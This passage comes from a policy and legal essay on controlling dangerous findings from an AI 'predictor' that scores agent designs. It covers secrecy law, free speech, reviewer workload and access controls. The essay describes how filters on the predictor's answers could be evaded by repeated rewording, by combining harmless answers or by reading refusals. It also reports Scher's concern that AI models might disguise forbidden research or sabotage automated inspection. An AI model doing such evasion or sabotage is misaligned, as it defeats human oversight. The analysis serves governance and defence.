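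The most likely substitute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to give priority to defence orders. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and nobody had challenged the order in court before it was revoked. Mark and Scher consider the Act a poor basis for secrecy because its purpose is to secure supplies of scarce goods, and model weights are easy to copy. Export law would also be inadequate, because even the bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access to models would not stop an American laboratory from publishing a predictor's answers.

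Even with new authority, an agency would need time to write its rules. Mark and Scher list the main stages and how long each can take.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| White House review of the proposed rule | Up to 90 |
| Public comment | 30 to 60, or 180 for a complex rule |
| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 |
| Approval to collect information from companies | Up to 268 |
| Total, with full reviews and one stage after another | 478 to 628 |

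Mark and Scher estimate that approval to collect information takes 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Using 208 days would lower the total to between 418 and 568 days. Some stages might overlap, but none of these totals includes the time needed to draft the rule and answer public comments.

The laboratory's predictor would give nearly 4.8 million answers in 478 days and nearly 6.3 million in 628 days. If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall over that time to between about a quarter and a seventh of its starting level. If an agency defined dangerous agents by computing power at the start, its definition could be out of date by the end.

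Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps. The law already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, for emergencies, and for "good cause". Judges accepted a good-cause exception for a 2003 aviation security rule on pilots' certificates, but a district court later blocked the mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had misused it. If an agency skipped public comment without clear permission from Congress, a court might strike down its rule.

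A born-secret law would avoid much of the delay, since secrecy would begin with the statute. The nuclear rule operated for about half a century before officials published their classification rules as regulations in 1998. But the law's coverage would depend on the definition Congress had written, and Congress rarely amends a law as fast as AI changes.

### Is a machine's answer speech?

This section has so far treated the recipe as speech. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody with constitutional rights communicates through them. Salib reasons that developers build a system to say almost anything and cannot predict what it will say, so they are not communicating through its outputs. Users are not either, because they want an answer they have not already thought of. The AI system has no constitutional rights,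 and a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

Salib still sees some First Amendment protection for AI outputs. Americans have an interest in hearing even speakers who lack First Amendment rights, such as foreigners abroad, and they can use AI outputs as tools for their own speech. But the government may limit that listening for any "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason, and it may regulate the tools if the regulation passes intermediate scrutiny.

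Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, gives listeners much more weight. The Supreme Court has protected advertising and foreign propaganda largely for the sake of their audiences. Likewise, the government could not ban Aristotle's works, even though the dead have no constitutional rights. Volokh adds that developers shape what a model says by choosing its training data and adjusting its behaviour, somewhat as a publisher directs a newspaper. Ordinary First Amendment rules, including the rule against prior restraints, would therefore apply to AI outputs. Salib and Volokh agree that listeners matter, and disagree mainly about how strong a reason the government needs to stop them from hearing something.

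Other scholars reach Salib's conclusion by different arguments. Lawfare describes one argument that a model's output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows its content at the moment the model produces it, and another that models do not intend to communicate. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the first argument would deny protection to every output of a system trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights.

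Trial courts have begun to consider how the First Amendment applies to AI chatbots, mostly in lawsuits over harm to individuals. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this conclusion is contrary to "law and logic". In another case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

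In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit over false statements its AI generated about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision is compatible with either view, because people can also sue over defamation written by humans.

A ruling from San Jose the next month may be more relevant to predictors, although it concerned large technology companies' recommendations to users. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) summarises the ruling as saying that the First Amendment protects a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Techdirt thinks the ruling is badly wrong. A predictor that gives one design out of thousands a high score is doing something like recommending it, so a court that followed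 this reasoning might protect the score less than the text of the recipe. However, trial court rulings do not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court had never decided whether a language model's output is speech when Mark and Scher wrote.

The laboratory's log is a more extreme case than a chatbot conversation, because one program wrote the recipe and another scored it. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) suggests that judges look at evidence of human involvement, such as whether people's prompts meaningfully shape the results and whether the system operates without human instruction. Mwafulirwa thinks current chatbots still involve people enough to be protected. The unread log might not qualify, since a person did little more than choose the topic and start the program.

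The position changes once a scientist at the laboratory reads the recipe, thinks it is important and writes it up. An astronomer has a free speech right to publish a telescope's measurements even though the telescope has no such right. Salib's argument therefore gives the government little help in defending a law against publishing AI research, because that law would silence human authors. It would help more with a law restricting what a predictor may answer. A statute that required the guardrail to return "noprediction" to questions about dangerous agents would apply before any human had adopted the answer, and under Salib's approach it would face a fairly easy test. Under Volokh's approach, the laboratory's scientists could still object that the government was stopping them from learning something.

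### Where would the boundary run?

The Atomic Energy Act is broad, but everything it covers concerns atomic weapons or particular materials, and a physicist can usually tell whether a calculation is about plutonium. AI design has no such marker, because a training method that produces a better medical assistant may also produce a better dangerous agent. Both, for example, need ways to keep track of a long task. Article VIII depends on separating particular applications from "general cognitive capabilities", but a method developed for one application often turns out to work generally.

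Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow, with little effect outside AI, but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. Researchers could ask the Research Controls division about doubtful cases, and the division would update the definitions as the technology changed. This is sensible, but it would be hard to defend in an American court. A licensing system needs clear standards, and it is harder to show that a definition is clear when officials can freely rewrite it. The Ninth Circuit objected to the encryption rules partly because they gave officials too much discretion.

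Congress could write a narrower law that restricts only complete specifications for general-purpose agents that run unsupervised for more than a set number of days. That would cover the recipe but not the regularity, and it would give judges a definite standard to apply. It would also be easy to evade, because the laboratory could publish the training order in one paper and the method of tracking tasks in another. Officials could close that gap by restricting the parts as well, but the law would then cover much of ordinary AI research. The narrow version still seems better, because it has a more realistic chance in court and because a complete design with a high score saves a builder more time than scattered parts do.

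### Would secrecy slow safety research?

People who want to make agents safe need to know how agents work. An outside researcher might find a fault like the one in the laboratory's warning, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper Chip, but only if the design is open to study. Article VIII might even prohibit Bengio and colleagues' question about a safe superintelligent agent, because a good answer would probably also help people build an unsafe one.

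Scher and colleagues would answer that safety research needs time more than it needs new designs. They think researchers have made little progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and that a long halt would let them catch up. Controlled research could continue under supervision. But one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is years of success in solving alignment problems. To build that record, researchers would have to test their methods on capable systems and compare results. The treaty would limit how capable those systems could be and might limit what researchers could publish.

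It is hard to say how much secrecy would hinder safety researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which takes the case for restricting algorithmic secrets seriously, leaves the question open and asks how much the secure rooms required for classified work slow down government projects. A law that let vetted safety researchers share restricted designs would do less damage than a complete ban. But as the bird flu papers showed, the government would need to set up the vetting and the legal permissions before the first dangerous result appeared.

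### Laboratories abroad

An American secrecy law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Paris, which is why Scher and colleagues want a treaty. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some later estimates are shorter. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The treaty's members would therefore use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt dangerous projects by other means if those failed.

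It would also have to check that members were obeying the research ban. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical, while millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

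An accurate predictor would make those numbers much less reassuring. A small team without any of the critical people could propose designs and let the predictor judge them. Chip monitoring would help only partly, because the treaty's computing limits apply to training, and the predictor gives its answers after training has finished. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Once such a predictor existed, inspectors would have to examine the questions people asked it.

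## Can review built for single papers handle thousands of machine answers a day?

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers was manageable partly because there were few to review. An inspector who had to examine a predictor's answers would first have to deal with the number of them, even before the difficulty of judging each one.

Fabio Urbina and colleagues gave an early warning about this in 2022. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to speak, so it tested how its own drug-design software could be misused. The software normally used toxicity data to avoid dangerous molecules. The team had it look for toxic ones instead, and it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery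 Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

The team did not narrow down the list or make any of the substances. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, objected that what looks possible in theory often fails in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, likewise says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, not that the molecules were toxic. But untested candidates are harder to review than proven ones, because nobody knows which deserve attention. One person spending half an hour on each would need about ten years of full-time work to read what the computer produced overnight.

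### How many reviewers would the laboratory need?

An automated filter could read the answers first and pass only suspicious ones to people. Nobody has measured how well this would work for design findings, so the following inputs are assumptions:

- The predictor gives 10,000 answers a day.
- 1 percent of them are sensitive.
- The filter is right 95 percent of the time, on sensitive and harmless answers alike.
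- A reviewer spends 30 minutes on each flagged answer, works eight hours a day and makes no mistakes.

Then 100 of the day's answers are sensitive and 9,900 are harmless. The filter catches 95 of the sensitive ones and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, or 495. The reviewers receive 590 answers, about five-sixths of them harmless, and need 295 hours to read them. That is a day's work for about 37 people, and since the predictor also runs at weekends, the laboratory would have to employ about 52.

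In general, if the predictor gives *N* answers, a share *p* of them is sensitive, and the filter is right with probability *a*, then:

- flagged answers = *N*[*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]
- missed answers = *Np*(1 − *a*)

When sensitive answers are rare, nearly all the flagged answers are harmless ones, which are counted in the second term in the brackets. The table repeats the calculation with fewer sensitive answers and with a better filter.

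| Share sensitive | Filter accuracy | Flags a day | Harmless flags | Reviewers on duty | Missed a day | Missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 590 | 495 | 37 | 5 | 1,825 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 509 | about 500 | 32 | 0.5 | about 183 |
| 1% | 99% | 198 | 99 | 12 | 1 | 365 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 110 | 100 | 7 | 0.1 | about 37 |

With the 95 percent filter, making sensitive answers ten times rarer reduces the number of reviewers needed by only five. The work also becomes duller, because each remaining reviewer sees a sensitive answer about once every three working days and may stop expecting one. Misses fall tenfold but still total about 183 a year, and the recipe could be among them.

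A laboratory could cut the workload by running a second filter on the flagged answers. If this filter is also right 95 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, the flags fall from 590 to 115, and about seven reviewers can read them. But the second filter also discards some sensitive answers the first one caught, so the misses nearly double, to almost 10 a day.

Half an hour may be too short to review a new kind of agent design. The Energy Department's director of classification can take up to 90 days over a new question. If each flagged answer took a full working day, the laboratory would need 590 reviewers on duty, all of them experts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people do research relevant to the most advanced AI. Even at half an hour per answer, a hundred laboratories like this one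 would need 3,700 reviewers on duty, and most qualified people would probably rather do research.

Better filters would help a great deal. A perfect filter would leave 100 sensitive answers a day for people to read, which six or seven reviewers could handle. The law could also require review only of what leaves the laboratory, as prepublication review traditionally does, and most of the 10,000 answers never will. That would suit a laboratory that keeps its log private, but it would do little for a company that sells access to a predictor, because every answer goes straight to a customer.

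### How accurate are the filters governments already use?

The best public figures come from the US State Department. Its historically important classified cables become public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret, and the number due for review keeps growing. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) calls human review "unsustainable" at that volume and reports that AI had reviewed 450,000 cables. In a trial on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, an AI model agreed with human reviewers about 96 percent of the time, according to Government Executive (2023).

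*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, by the department's analysts Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), explains that the model scores each of the 1998 cables from 0 to 1. It marks cables below 0.10 for release and those above 0.90 for continued secrecy, and people read the rest. At first, 39 percent of the cables fell in that middle range. After reviewers checked a sample and the analysts retrained the model on the results, the share dropped to 8 percent.

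In a second check, human reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of the retrained model's decisions to release a cable but only 58.1 percent of its decisions to withhold one. Stehle and colleagues blame the low figure on reviewers who had misread the guidance, but they had expected only 85 percent agreement on withheld cables, against 99 percent on released ones. Such a gap is normal when secrets are rare, which is also why most of the laboratory's flags are harmless. In the end people reviewed 20 percent of the cables, and the department kept about 2 percent secret.

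These results are good for old cables, but the 99.5 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because a program that released everything would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The retrained model marked 91 percent of all cables for release. If 0.5 percent of those were mistakes, the model on its own would have wrongly released nearly half a percent of all cables. The department withheld only 2 percent, so those mistakes would be almost a fifth of the sensitive cables. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten disagreements in a sample of 2,037. A department might accept that rate for diplomatic reports from 1998, but it would be alarming for recipes.

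Cables also come with context that helps a filter. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and identified 90 percent of the classified ones, with under 11 percent false positives. One sign of secrecy was that a cable carried high-level communications. Every entry in the predictor's log comes from the same program, so a filter would have to rely on the content alone.

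The Pentagon wants to use AI on new secrets as well as old ones. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system in October 2026, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials have made. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher, warned that AI might misclassify information faster than people do. But the manual process sets a low standard, since the Air Force says it has high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

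### Harmless answers that add up

Wallin also mentioned an "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary works out a secret from pieces that officials released one at a time. A predictor makes this easy to do on purpose. Someone who wants the recipe could ask separately about the agent's parts, the order of training, and the method for keeping track of a long task, and each answer might be harmless enough to pass the filter.

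Officials can classify a combination of individually harmless items, but somebody has to notice it first. A day's 10,000 answers can be combined into about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. No staff could read them all, and even with a program, officials would have to guess which groups were worth checking.

A more practical method is to record the answers each user has received and judge every new answer together with them. The predictor is well suited to this because the context for its estimate could include those earlier answers. But the record is incomplete if the user has several accounts, uses another company's predictor, or finds one of the pieces in a published paper.

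Refusals can also reveal information when combined. If a guardrail withholds an answer mainly when the design is likely to work, a user who submits 1,000 designs and gets "no prediction" for three of them has a short list of designs worth building. A laboratory could follow the nuclear no-comment rule and withhold every score for a whole class of designs, but it would then withhold many more harmless answers.

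### Nobody who knows what is new

Most systems for reviewing dangerous research start with a scientist recognising that a project might be dangerous. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in universities, where the lead investigator flags a project and a review board then helps assess it. No one plays that role for the predictor's log. The scientists may not have read the recipe, and the program that generated it did not single it out from the day's other proposals.

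A filter is a poor substitute because it learns from earlier decisions. The American Historical Association says the State Department's algorithm "does not actually understand the information it is categorizing." It works because the cables of 1998 resemble those of 1997, and the department keeps people involved partly to notice when the topics change. An important finding about agents may not resemble anything classified before. A filter for agent designs would need some way to detect when earlier decisions don't cover a finding, as nuclear reviewers do when their classification guides don't cover a subject.

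Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch dangerous requests. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well this software handles unfamiliar material. They used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and sent the results to four developers of screening software. The software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous designs, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). After the developers updated their programs, each version missed only a few percent.

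The update is encouraging, but it came after ten months of confidential work by people who already knew what the filters were missing. Developers cannot fix a gap that nobody has found. The danger may also have been smaller than the number of misses suggests, since Hanke and colleagues note that redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests.

The predictor could do part of the missing author's job. A laboratory could use it to estimate how likely each answer is to be new to specialists, or how much time the answer would save someone building an agent, and show reviewers the highest-scoring answers first. This would probably help more than keyword lists. But reviewers would then rely on the same system that produced the findings to decide what to read, and if it was wrong about a design, it could easily be wrong about the design's importance too.

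### Asking again

A user can seek a withheld answer from a predictor by rephrasing the question, whereas recovering the methods missing from the bird flu papers in 2012 would have required laboratory experiments. If the filter misses 5 percent of sensitive answers and attempts are independent, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success and 45 give a 90 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will usually catch similar ones. But a determined user would deliberately vary the wording, and could have a program do it. Scher expects users, and perhaps AI models themselves, to disguise forbidden research as something permitted so that classifiers miss it.

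The laboratory could regenerate the withheld recipe without anyone trying to evade the rules. Its program proposes thousands of designs a day, and the next day's batch may include a close variant. Reviewers would have to recognise and withhold the variant every time it appeared.

Another predictor could also give the same answer. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, which considers removing dangerous information from training data, accepts that states may be able to rebuild the data and models themselves. AI research may need fewer resources than that. Scher cites an estimate that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to find about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Someone could also steal the finding, and Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

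### Automated review and tiered access

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on certain AI research. One is automated prepublication review. Organisations likely to do restricted research would submit their results before publishing, and classifiers would speed up the checking. These organisations would also register their research plans in advance. An AI system would review their code and tell inspectors only about possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. On monitored chips, classifiers would read everything users asked and models answered.

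People would step in only when the automated checks found something. Scher gives no error rates, but on the assumptions above, a single laboratory's checks would find something 590 times a day. Scher acknowledges that outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that the automated review took place every time, and that the reviewing AI could be tricked or could sabotage the inspection. Scher also acknowledges that registering plans would mainly prevent accidental violations, because someone who intends to break the rules can leave the project off the form.

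A scheme for sharing sensitive findings with vetted people already exists on a small scale. Wittmann and colleagues did not want to publish all their data and code, so they gave the sensitive parts to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how it works:

1. The data and code are in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
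2. A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate.
4. The researcher signs an agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose the material.

The scheme also provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment funds the scheme. The journal *Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

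The biosecurity board had wanted a similar access scheme for the bird flu papers, but officials could not set it up in time. Wittmann and colleagues kept their project confidential for two years and arranged their scheme early, while they were preparing the paper. They also did not need a government to run the scheme.

This arrangement would work well for the laboratory's warning. IBBIS or a similar body could hold the exact conditions that make the agents fail and release them to companies and safety researchers with a reason to see them. But the scheme handles material from one paper, and the researchers who wrote it sorted that material into tiers. Under the first set of assumptions, the laboratory's reviewers would send on 95 sensitive answers a day, or nearly 35,000 a year. A committee could not debate the tier for each one, so it would have to set rules for whole categories and let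 software apply them, which would bring back the filter's errors.

### Controlling the predictor instead of its answers

Urbina and colleagues proposed controls on the software that had produced the 40,000 molecules in their experiment. Reviewing the molecules one by one would have made little sense, since anyone with the software could have produced another 40,000 the next night. Under the proposal, users would have to prove their credentials before getting access to sensitive models, data or code. They might also have to request molecules through an interface that restricted what the software produced and how much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help make weapons.

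Controlling the system avoids many of the problems of controlling each finding. Officials make one decision about a predictor instead of 3.65 million a year about its answers. If the predictor does not answer questions about agent designs, there are no answers to combine and no withheld answers to regenerate, at least on that machine. But on the first set of assumptions, the laboratory would lose 9,900 harmless answers a day to stop 100 sensitive ones.

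Each of the precedents contains some control over systems as well as findings.

| Precedent | What it offers for controlling a predictor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | Guarded materials, vetted staff and inspectors on site | A predictor needs no rare material or distinctive plant |
| Bird flu research | Review of a project before anyone pays for it | The rules mostly bind those who take federal money |
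| Encryption export controls | Licences to send weights abroad or give foreigners access | Americans can use the predictor freely at home |
| The encryption weaknesses of 2026 | Companies' own limits on what their models will help with | It relies on a few cooperative companies |

Scher points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and suggests placing auditors in AI organisations in the same way. An auditor could check, without reading the answers, that the guardrail was on and that nobody had raised its threshold.

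Hanke and colleagues develop the bird flu approach by proposing that reviewers assess biological AI models before anyone builds them, if developers can reasonably expect a dangerous ability or plan to train on sensitive data. Early review matters because developers can't take back a model's weights once they publish them, and fewer than 1.5 percent of more than 1,100 biological models in one survey had any safeguards. But Hanke and colleagues think this works best for models built for one purpose, because general-purpose AI can develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. A predictor is general-purpose, so a reviewer might not foresee how good it would be at agent design. The laboratory's plan to ask it 10,000 questions a day about agents is much easier to assess in advance.

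Limiting who may ask is less drastic than forbidding the questions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access to the tools and argues that managing access also makes it possible to oversee their use. For a predictor, that oversight may matter more than the restriction itself. With a known group of users, the operator can keep a full record of what each has learned, and 45 rewordings of the same question would stand out. Scher adds that close monitoring of AI systems meets fewer legal objections than close monitoring of researchers.

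The strictest controls would apply to the model and the chips. Scher suggests that an agreement could let chips run only approved models, or forbid training any model that is good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5 percent of its training data. Both are hard to enforce, because similar technical locks on films and music have a poor record and nobody can currently prove that a model lacks an ability. The limit on code might also fail to stop a predictor, which could learn about agent designs from scientific papers.

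These methods apply only to predictors that officials know about. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Answering questions takes far less computing power than training, so a group with a stolen copy of a small enough predictor could stay under the limit and ask it anything.
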